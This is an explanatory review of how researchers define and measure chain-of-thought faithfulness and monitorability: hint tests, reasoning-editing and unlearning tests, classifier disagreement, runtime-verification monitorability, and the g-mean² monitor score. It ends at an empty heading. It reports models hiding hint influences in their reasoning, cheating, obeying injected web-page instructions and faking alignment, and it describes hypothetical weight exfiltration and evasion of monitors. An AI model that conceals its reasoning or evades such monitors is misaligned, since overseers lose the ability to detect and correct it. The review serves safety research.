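Many AI researchers who study chains of thought cite the same definition of "faithfulness", from a 2020 paper, but they measure it with tests that often give different results on the same text.

### The definition and its contrast with plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They trace the term to a 1985 paper. They were writing before chains of thought became common, when a typical explanation was a heat map that coloured each word of the input according to how much it supposedly influenced the answer.

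Jacovi and Goldberg mainly worried that researchers confused faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose developers train one program to explain another's decisions, using explanations that people have written. Its explanations will sound human, but nothing connects them to how the other program decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will take it for the program's real reasoning.

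Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, since they would need to know already how the model reasoned, and then they would not need an explanation. They also conclude that researchers should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation's help. They describe a hypothetical system whose heat maps highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the first kind more convincing, trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though every map was unfaithful. In current terms, the maps would have high utility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

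The argument against human grading is strong, but without such grading researchers have no obvious way to check an explanation. They have to test faithfulness indirectly, and every indirect test depends on an assumption about how reasoning shows up in behaviour.

### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the research of the time:

- Two models make the same predictions if, and only if, they reason in the same way.
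- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if, and only if, its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

They did not endorse these claims, and counterexamples are easy to find. A small network that adds using waves gets the same sums as a program that carries digits, so identical answers can come from different reasoning.

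Researchers mostly used the assumptions to show that some method of explanation was unfaithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because any explanation is simpler than the process it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. If faithfulness is a yes-or-no property, every method eventually fails. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. Researchers could then say when a method was faithful enough for a practical purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise ask whether a chain of thought reflects the model's reasoning well enough to support responsible use.

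Deciding what the scale should count is harder. Suppose a model bases a diagnosis on nine symptoms and a colleague's remark, and its text reports the symptoms but leaves out the remark. If the scale counts causes, the text scores 90%. But if the remark alone wrongly changed the diagnosis from an underactive thyroid to depression, the text omits the one cause that explains the mistake.

### Two other uses of the word

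Researchers who work on summarization and hallucination use "faithful" for text that agrees with its source. If an article reports that a company sold 40,000 cars, a summary that gives the same number is faithful to the article, however the model arrived at it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates this from the faithfulness of reasoning and reports that many researchers confuse the two. A response can easily have one without the other. If a model wrongly treats penguins as fish and its stated reasoning includes this mistake, the reasoning is a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, even if the user's document calls penguins birds.

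In mechanistic interpretability, the word also describes circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe perform particular tasks. They call a circuit faithful if it behaves like the whole model when they switch off the rest of the network or hold it at an average level. For example, if the whole model scores the right answer 4 units above a wrong one and the circuit alone scores it 3.6 units above, the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. This test compares part of the network with the whole, so it does not require any text to judge. In the medical case, a researcher might find a faithful circuit that carries the influence of the colleague's remark, and use it to show that the model's written explanation is unfaithful.

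### Hint tests

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of chains of thought. It adds something to the prompt that could influence a model's answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. As Wang and colleagues describe it, one question was whether the sentence "LeBron James took a corner kick" is plausible, given that James plays basketball. In one version of the test, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. In another, they added a remark that the user thought the answer was A. Models often changed their answers to match, but their reasoning usually didn't mention the pattern or the remark.

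Turpin's group measured how far accuracy fell. Later researchers looked only at answers that a hint had changed, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did so 25% and 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

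A hint test is useful because researchers know one real cause of the answer, having planted it themselves. But a model could mention the hint, invent the rest of its explanation and still pass. The test also can't detect influences that nobody thought to plant.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object that a text can omit a hint without being false. A network carries out a vast number of calculations at once, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. They argue that many texts that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they ran hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the changed answers counted as unfaithful in every setting. In a further test of these same texts, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in 60% of cases for one model and one kind of hint, so the reasoning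 did affect the answer.

They also generated 128 responses to each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the hint. For one model, and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint at random in only 10% of its attempts has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a doctor normally sees only one attempt.

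They got better evidence from a swap. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. The hinted answer became more likely, so the text itself carried part of the hint's influence. But this doesn't make it a true account. Three paragraphs that stretch every symptom to fit depression would also push a model towards that diagnosis, while leaving out why the writer had stretched the symptoms.

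Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, but it was unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the texts that mentioned it. They repeated the other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the model's reasoning rather than the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, took this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning.

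The first test involved cutting off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after four, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the rest. Including the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

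In the second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. A model that was ignoring its own reasoning would still have answered 7.2%.

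Both tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is true. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the decision can still be accurate, and that reasoning the model relies on can be inaccurate. A student who instantly recognises the capital of France and then writes "I remembered this from school" has given a true explanation that had no effect on the answer. A model that ignores a planted mistake may have read the text and noticed the error.

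The test results therefore depend on how hard a question is. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a capable model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, so a low score may only show that it didn't need any. Wang and colleagues cite two later studies that found larger models more faithful, and suggest that existing measures may be too simple.

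### Rewording and replacing it

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a model could be using its text in ways that readers cannot see, such as by encoding information in its choice of words. They had another model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the first model continue. Its accuracy barely changed on almost all the sets of questions, so the exact wording probably carried nothing important.

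Paraphrasing an explanation can reveal a hidden code, but not an ordinary falsehood. For example, "the symptoms point to depression" and "these signs suggest that the patient is depressed" are equally misleading if the diagnosis was actually based on a colleague's remark.

A model might also use the extra tokens as time to calculate, whatever they contain. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately, which suggests that it was not using the dots to do useful calculations. The test covered one model in 2023, so it does not show what current reasoning models can do.

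Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning, so they could not say how much weight to give each test. This was the main limitation of all four tests.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, go further and argue that tests like these do not measure faithfulness. The tests examine only a model's outputs, so they can show at most that those outputs are consistent with each other, which Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency. A consistent explanation can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) also classifies the tests as measures of self-consistency, but proposes using them to train models to be more faithful.

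### Removing knowledge from the parameters

If a researcher deletes the statement that rest is good for health from a model's written reasoning, the model can still use that fact, because it was also learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the network itself. They use the term contextual faithfulness for what tests that edit the text measure, and parametric faithfulness for whether the text matches the knowledge in the parameters that the model draws on.

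In one test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question with and without reasoning, and keep only the questions where it gives the same answer both times. They split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they make a copy of the model and adjust its parameters until the information in that sentence becomes less likely. They then ask the copy the same question without letting it reason. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, they count the whole reasoning text as faithful.

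This works only if the adjustment is precise, because badly damaging the model would change many of its answers. On other questions from the same set, the adjusted models gave the same answer as before at least about 95% of the time. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Across four models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the texts passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, more texts passed this test than passed a version of the planted-mistake test. Tutek and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, since a model with two routes to an answer can lose one and still give the same answer. They also asked people how well individual steps supported the answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much the step affected the model's answer, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgement.

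The test comes closer to the network's workings than the others do, but a long text can pass with only one important sentence. The test also excludes questions where reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the text had the most effect. And because researchers can only remove knowledge that the text contains, the test can't show what the model left out.

The 900 tokens about the woman with an underactive thyroid could therefore fail one test and pass others without contradiction. They fail the hint test because they never mention the colleague. They might pass the planted-mistake test, if changing a symptom changes the diagnosis. They might also pass the unlearning test, if the model picks depression even without reasoning and stops doing so once it has unlearned that depression can cause weight gain.

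### Three classifiers on the same answers

Researchers who agree to use a hint test still have to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this decision matters.

Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights are public. The hints pointed to a wrong answer and came in five kinds. The model might read that a professor favoured the answer (sycophancy), or that it had given that answer itself earlier (consistency). In the others, the answer appeared in data attached to the question (metadata), the hint concerned how the answer would be graded (grader), or the information was improper to use (unethical). In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then had three classifiers decide whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

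- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A combined classifier ran the same search and then had three language models vote on whatever the search had missed. It gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap between the combined classifier and Sonnet depended heavily on the kind of hint:

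| Hint | Cases | Combined classifier | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

(Young's figures for the keyword search do not add up. Those for the individual models match the stated total of 74.4%, but those for the kinds of hint average 81.9%. The comparison between the other two classifiers does not depend on them.)

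The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the combined classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved the other way, from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 (1 would mean the same order), but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with one classifier and 74.8% with the other. Chen's group had reported 39% for it, though with a different prompt and model version.

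Kappa, in the last column, measures how much two classifiers agree beyond chance. For the sycophancy hints, both classifiers accepted 1,095 cases and both rejected 54. The combined classifier alone accepted 883, and Sonnet alone accepted 2. They therefore agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 56.5%.

Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The combined classifier accepted 1,978 cases (97.25%) and Sonnet accepted 1,097 (53.93%). If they had decided independently, both would have accepted 0.9725 × 0.5393, or 52.4% of cases, and both would have rejected 0.0275 × 0.4607, or 1.3%. Expected agreement is the sum, 53.7%. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

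(0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The two classifiers disagreed almost entirely because Sonnet applied a stricter standard to the same texts. Of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet accepted, the combined classifier accepted all but 2. Given how often each classifier accepted a case, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064, so the low value does not mean that their judgments were unrelated.

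### Mention and dependence

In a typical case from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and adds that it also arrives at B. The keyword search finds the word "professor" and counts the text as faithful. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental and the chemistry as the reason. Young calls the first standard "mention" and the second "dependence".

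Young considers both readings defensible, since the model may have worked the problem out itself. But in all these cases the model had given a different answer without the hint, which is good evidence that the hint mattered, although any change to a prompt can occasionally change the answer when the decision is close. A text that claims independent agreement with the professor is therefore probably false in most of these cases, and Sonnet is right to reject it as an account of the model's reasoning. The keyword search is right on a separate point, that a reader can learn from the text that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

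A mention may therefore satisfy safety researchers, who want a warning, but not interpretability researchers, who want a true explanation. Efficiency researchers who only want to check that shorter reasoning is no less faithful may adopt either standard, along with the classifier from an earlier study.

Differences in strictness don't explain all of the disagreement between the classifiers. For metadata hints, Sonnet accepted 297 cases that the combined classifier rejected, and the combined classifier accepted 151 that Sonnet rejected. In one example, a model wrote that D seemed most consistent with the "expected format", and Sonnet counted this as a reference to the attached data, which is a generous reading. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably error, but Young had no human labels to measure how much.

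Results also depend on which part of a model's output researchers examine. In the companion study, *Lie to Me*, Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young recommends that researchers publish their exact classification method, apply at least two classifiers and report the range of results. The second classifier can be cheap, since running Sonnet on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

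### One concept measured badly, or several under one name

Someone who thinks faithfulness is a single concept can argue that it remains one even when its tests disagree, just as two bathroom scales that disagree don't show that there are two kinds of weight. On this view, the definition is clear enough, and a model's answer has real causes whether or not anyone can find them. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and say the problem is that the tests don't follow it.

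Their alternative compares what happens inside the network when it produces the answer and the explanation. They swap some words in the input so that the right answer changes. Then they restore the network's original internal states one at a time and record how much of the original answer comes back, which maps the states that mattered. They make a second map for the explanation and measure how similar the two are. If the same states produced both, the explanation is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer. This method matches the definition more closely than looking for keywords, although an explanation could draw on the same states as the answer and still describe them wrongly.

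The single-concept view also has experimental support. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do better on one test and checked whether they improved on others. Training on an editing test, such as one with planted mistakes, improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on contextual tests in 47 of 55 cases. If the tests had nothing in common, about half the cases should have improved.

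The same study also contains some of the best evidence that "faithfulness" covers several concepts. When the researchers trained on one editing test and measured another, scores rose in only 96 of 144 cases. Training models to respond to planted mistakes made them worse on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases. This is expected, because a model does well on the mistake test if changes to its text alter the answer, and on the paraphrase test if they don't. The texts that improved most on the contextual tests were mostly different from those that improved most on the unlearning test. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because, as Young had shown, the results depend too much on how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

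*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explicitly divides the concept into sufficiency (whether the reasoning alone settles the answer), completeness (whether anything important reaches the answer without passing through the reasoning) and necessity (whether the answer needs the reasoning). On one of its measures of necessity, two models ranked in the opposite order from the one expected. This does not by itself show that the measure is faulty, because the expected order came from labels for whether the models had put an influence into words, which is only one meaning of "faithful".

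Young also favours several concepts of faithfulness, which he calls a family of related constructs. He cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the idea that the term has multiple valid definitions, but this overstates their position. They complained that researchers kept inventing inconsistent definitions, and they wanted the field to develop a formal one.

Better instruments would remove many of the errors in current tests, but they would not end the disagreement between the two views. With perfect knowledge of the network, researchers would know whether the professor's remark changed the answer and whether the model had done the chemistry. They would still have to decide how to grade a text that truthfully mentions the professor but falsely claims an independent conclusion. Someone who wants a true explanation would fail it, while someone who wants a warning might pass it.

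The case for several concepts is therefore stronger, at least for the scores that researchers now publish. The 2020 definition describes a single aim, but an account can state something false, leave out a decisive cause, or have no effect on the answer, and each fault can occur without the others. Treating all the resulting scores as measurements of one quantity would be a jingle fallacy. If efficiency training cuts both the repeated passes over the symptoms and the sentence about the colleague, the score on the hint test falls, but the score on the planted-mistake test may rise because each remaining sentence matters more to the answer. Two research groups could then both measure correctly, with one reporting that shorter reasoning is more faithful and the other that it is less faithful.

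## Monitorability: from software verification to AI safety

A model's written reasoning can warn safety researchers of a behaviour if it lets a monitor detect that behaviour, even if the text is not a complete and true account of how the model reasoned. AI researchers have called this property monitorability since 2025. Computer scientists who check software while it runs have used the same word since 2006, with a stricter meaning.

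### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a program will never break a rule, but this takes an accurate model of the program, which they may not have. Runtime verification can do without one. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that reads a running program's events one at a time and gives one of three verdicts on a rule: true, false or undecided. A web server may run indefinitely, but the monitor has only ever seen the beginning of the run, known as a prefix. Researchers sort prefixes by what could still happen:

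- A prefix is good if every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- It is bad if every possible continuation breaks the rule.
- It is ugly if it is neither good nor bad and no further events can make it so. The monitor will stay undecided forever.

One example is the rule that a server never crashes. A crash makes the prefix bad, because nothing later can undo the crash. No prefix is good, since a server that has run for ten years could still crash tomorrow. The monitor can therefore never confirm the rule, but it can always catch a violation. No prefix is ugly, so the rule is monitorable.

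Another rule might require the server to make backups infinitely often, meaning that it never stops for good. A server that has made a thousand backups might never make another, and one that has gone a year without a backup might start again. So every prefix is ugly, and no monitor can ever reach a verdict. An engineer would have to choose a different rule, such as one backup every 24 hours.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an undecided prefix is not necessarily ugly. Suppose a door must stay locked until someone enters a code. While the door is locked and nobody has entered the code, the monitor is undecided, but the next event could satisfy or violate this requirement.

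### Two readings of one definition

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 as a property of a rule together with a particular prefix. A rule is monitorable after a prefix if some continuation would settle whether the rule holds. Later researchers wanted to call the rule itself monitorable, which could mean that it is monitorable after every prefix or after at least one.

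*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule that separates the two readings. The rule requires that either a success comes before any failure or recoveries happen infinitely often. A success that comes first satisfies the rule, but if a failure comes first, the rule holds only if recoveries happen infinitely often, which no finite run can settle. The rule is therefore monitorable after some prefixes but not all.

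Most later work counts a rule as monitorable only if it is monitorable after every prefix. Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks probably meant the weaker version, in which one such prefix is enough, because Pnueli and Zaks called a rule non-monitorable only if there was no prefix after which it was monitorable. Researchers still use both versions. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls the stronger one classical monitorability and the other weak monitorability.

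Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition, and serious errors in some that researchers often cite. They put the competing definitions in order by asking what each one requires of a monitor. Each row of this table adds a requirement to the one above:

| What the monitor must do | Example of a rule that passes this test but not the next |
|---|---|
| Never give a wrong verdict | Recoveries happen only finitely often |
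| Be able to reach a verdict on at least one run (the "some" reading) | A success comes before any failure, or recoveries happen infinitely often |
| Never get stuck where no verdict is possible (the "every" reading) | No failure ever happens, and a success eventually does |
| Catch every violation, or confirm every case where the rule holds | No failure ever happens |
| Do both | Only rules that every run satisfies or every run breaks |

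The rule in the third row shows why the definitions differ. A monitor can reject a run as soon as a failure happens. But it can't confirm the rule after a success, because a failure may follow, and it can't reject a run that continues forever without a success or a failure. Pnueli and Zaks's definition counts this rule as monitorable, while several others do not. Definitions that require fewer guarantees from a monitor can include more rules.

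### Whether AI researchers borrowed the word

There appears to be no evidence that AI researchers took the word "monitorability" from runtime verification. The position paper that did most to spread it, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cites no work from that field. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, credit Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI with arguing earlier in 2025 for a shift from faithfulness to monitorability.

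A comment by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a senior author of the position paper, shows why some researchers wanted a different word. When Korbak and colleagues announced the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objected that almost nothing in training pushes a chain of thought to be faithful. Shah replied that almost nothing pushes it to be grammatical either, yet it usually is. He had first written that the text would be "mostly-faithful" on hard tasks, but changed this to "monitorable", explaining, "I don't know what people mean by 'faithful'". He added that the paper had made the same substitution.

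Shah's argument from grammar is weaker than his reason for changing the word. Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor, answered the grammar argument with a sample of clipped, ungrammatical reasoning from an OpenAI model. But Shah had good reason to avoid the word "faithfulness", because so many tests go by that name.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) connects the two fields by proposing runtime verification as a way to guard language models. It assumes that a monitor has access to a model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, but not to the model's full reasoning.

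Monitorability means different things in runtime verification and AI safety, and treating the two as one concept would be a jingle fallacy. In runtime verification, the term usually describes a rule. A monitor checking the rule must never give a wrong verdict, and researchers can prove whether a given rule is monitorable. In AI safety, the term describes how well monitors work in practice. These monitors make mistakes, and monitorability is a matter of degree. Both fields study what an observer can learn from an incomplete record, and work in runtime verification found that this depends on what the observer has to guarantee.

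### The position paper of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. One lead author works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other at Apollo Research, a safety lab. Their co-authors came from the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic, and from the independent groups METR, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Futures Project and Truthful AI. Others were at the University of Montreal and the University of California, Berkeley. Four more researchers endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

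The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, was very happy to see the paper but wrote in the forum discussion that all it did was "create common knowledge" about the risk of losing readable reasoning.

The paper's main claim is that reading a model's chain of thought can catch some misbehaviour that other methods miss. Korbak and colleagues list three ways it had already helped. Models that cheated or obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a web page often said so in their reasoning. Models that only pretended to share their developers' goals often revealed this too, sometimes before doing anything wrong. Chains of thought also helped researchers find faulty tests, for example when a model had memorized the answers or realized it was being tested.

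### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might be monitorable. Necessity applies to hard tasks, where the model has to use the text as working memory. Propensity is the model's tendency to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to.

The difference matters because later training that discouraged a model from writing out its thoughts might end the habit on easy tasks, but the model would still need to do it on hard ones. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious harms to require hard tasks. A model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed, for instance, would probably need to plan at length. They admit that not every dangerous action takes much reasoning, and that nobody knows how much of the monitoring success so far came from models needing to write out their thoughts.

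"Chain of Thought Monitorability" defines the externalized reasoning property as the combination of two claims, that a model must write out its reasoning to solve sufficiently hard tasks and that people can, by default, understand what it writes. The property does not guarantee monitorability, because the model may write down some of its reasoning while the part a monitor needs stays inside the network.

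Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found such cases. They gave models hard classification problems, including medical diagnoses, with many possible answers. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. They then compared answers with and without a particular fact about the patient. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The models almost never wrote that either had affected their answers.

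Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing before it can make a diagnosis, but then take the patient's age into account in a single step inside the network. The text is necessary for the diagnosis but not for handling age, so a monitor that checks the text for the influence of age finds nothing.

They conclude that researchers should ask whether a model needs its chain of thought to process the specific thing a monitor is looking for. They expect the chain of thought to become monitorable when processing that thing takes many consecutive steps, but have not tested this. The problems they used were also harmless, and a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis. The results show that a chain of thought can be necessary and still leave out an important influence, but not that a model could carry out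 a long, dangerous plan without writing any of it down, which is the case Korbak and colleagues care about most.

### Why faithfulness tests are only a proxy

Korbak and colleagues describe tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability, but give two reasons why they are a poor one.

The tests do not separate necessity from propensity. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, so if it doesn't mention a hint, researchers learn about its habits but not about what it would write if it had to reason in the text. Most of the tests also use simple questions and answers, while the worst risks come from agents that take many actions.

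Korbak and colleagues suggest four kinds of test instead. Researchers could measure how readable a model's written reasoning is, how much the model can do without it, and whether changing it changes the answer. They could also test monitoring directly by letting agents misbehave in a safe environment and counting how often a monitor catches them. The direct test comes closest to measuring what safety researchers want to know, but it requires examples of misbehaviour.

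Emmons and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, developed a test of the first kind that is easy to run. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person needs to reach the answer). They graded only chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard questions, where the model being tested probably needed to reason in writing. All five models they tested scored above 95% of the maximum on both measures.

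These scores are encouraging about readability, but they reveal little about hidden influences. The 900 tokens about the woman with an underactive thyroid would not be graded, because the diagnosis was wrong. If the colleague's remark had pointed to the right diagnosis, a text that never mentioned the remark could still get full marks by giving enough medical reasoning. Emmons and colleagues say that their measure is separate from faithfulness and does not replace testing whether models can deliberately evade a monitor.

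### Recommendations and limits

Korbak and colleagues recommend that AI developers work towards standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when training and releasing models. For example, developers could go back to an earlier version if a model became less monitorable during training, or publicly explain a decision to use a new design without a readable chain of thought.

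They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if rewarding good reasoning steps made a model much safer. They also make no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought. Users who see it could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the text to look safe, which could make it less informative.

The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile" because several ordinary changes could end it. More reinforcement learning might cause the text to drift from readable English. Developers might reward the text itself for being short or inoffensive, which would change what it contains. New kinds of network might reason in long lists of numbers instead of words.

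The paper describes other limits. When a model does not need to write out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe. More capable models may do more of their reasoning inside the network, so fewer dangerous tasks would require written reasoning. Models that understand their situation well might also learn to avoid detection. The paper therefore recommends monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

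These concessions make the paper more credible but leave its recommendations vague. It lists as an open question how monitorable a chain of thought has to be before a developer can rely on it. Developers also had no agreed monitorability score to report.

### The measure g-mean²

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a score later in 2025. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) restates it in its simplest form as the product of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor catches. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that it lets pass. The score is called g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

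Suppose a model cheats in 100 programming tasks and works honestly in another 100. The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and passes 90 of the honest ones. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Multiplying sensitivity by specificity prevents a useless monitor from scoring well. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its score is 0, whereas averaging the two would give it 0.5. A monitor that flags runs by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

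The score does not depend on how common cheating is, which makes it easier to compare studies but harder to judge a monitor's practical value. If only 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, the same monitor catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 honest runs. It still scores 0.72, but only 8 of its 107 alarms are correct. The score also weights the two rates equally, so a monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and passes 80% of honest runs gets 0.72 as well, even though a safety team might much prefer it.

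### What the intervention version adds

In the programming example, someone can check the code to see whether the model cheated. It is harder to check whether a colleague's remark influenced the model's diagnosis, because the model might have diagnosed depression anyway. Researchers therefore ask the model the same question many times, with and without the remark, and compare how often each answer appears.

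Suppose the model picks depression in 80 of 100 runs with the remark and in 20 of 100 runs without it. The remark must account for at least 60 of the 80, or 75%. The researchers can't tell which runs those are, so they can't check the monitor's decisions one at a time.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, explain how Guan and colleagues dealt with this. If the monitor reports the remark's influence in 48 of the 80 runs, its observed rate is 0.6. Dividing by 0.75, the share of runs that the remark changed, gives a corrected sensitivity of 0.8, the same as 48 out of 60. Any result above 1 counts as 1. The correction assumes that all 48 detections are among the 60 runs that the remark changed, which is the most favourable assumption possible.

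This version also has two specificities, one for runs with the remark in which the model gave some other answer and one for runs without the remark. The score uses their geometric mean. If both are 0.9, the score is again 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Fu and colleagues, at Yale, point out that the corrected sensitivity is only an upper bound. In the worst case, 20 of the monitor's 48 detections fall on the 20 runs in which the model would have chosen depression anyway, so the monitor catches only 28 of the 60 runs that matter, or 47%. The true rate could be anywhere from 47% to 80%, and at 47% the score drops from 0.72 to 0.42. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026, but the Yale group says it derived its own independently.

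The gap can change a study's conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained one small model to write more monitorable reasoning, its score on one kind of task rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound but fell by 6.22 points under the lower bound. Someone using only the upper bound would have reported an improvement that may not have happened.

Bürger and colleagues raise a separate problem that affects the specificities. Suppose the model treats the remark as suspect and picks anaemia instead. The remark influenced the answer, but if a monitor flags that influence, the score counts it as a false alarm. Bürger and colleagues therefore report only the corrected sensitivity. This avoids penalizing correct detections, but a monitor that flags an influence in every run would then get a perfect score.

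### An information-theoretic account

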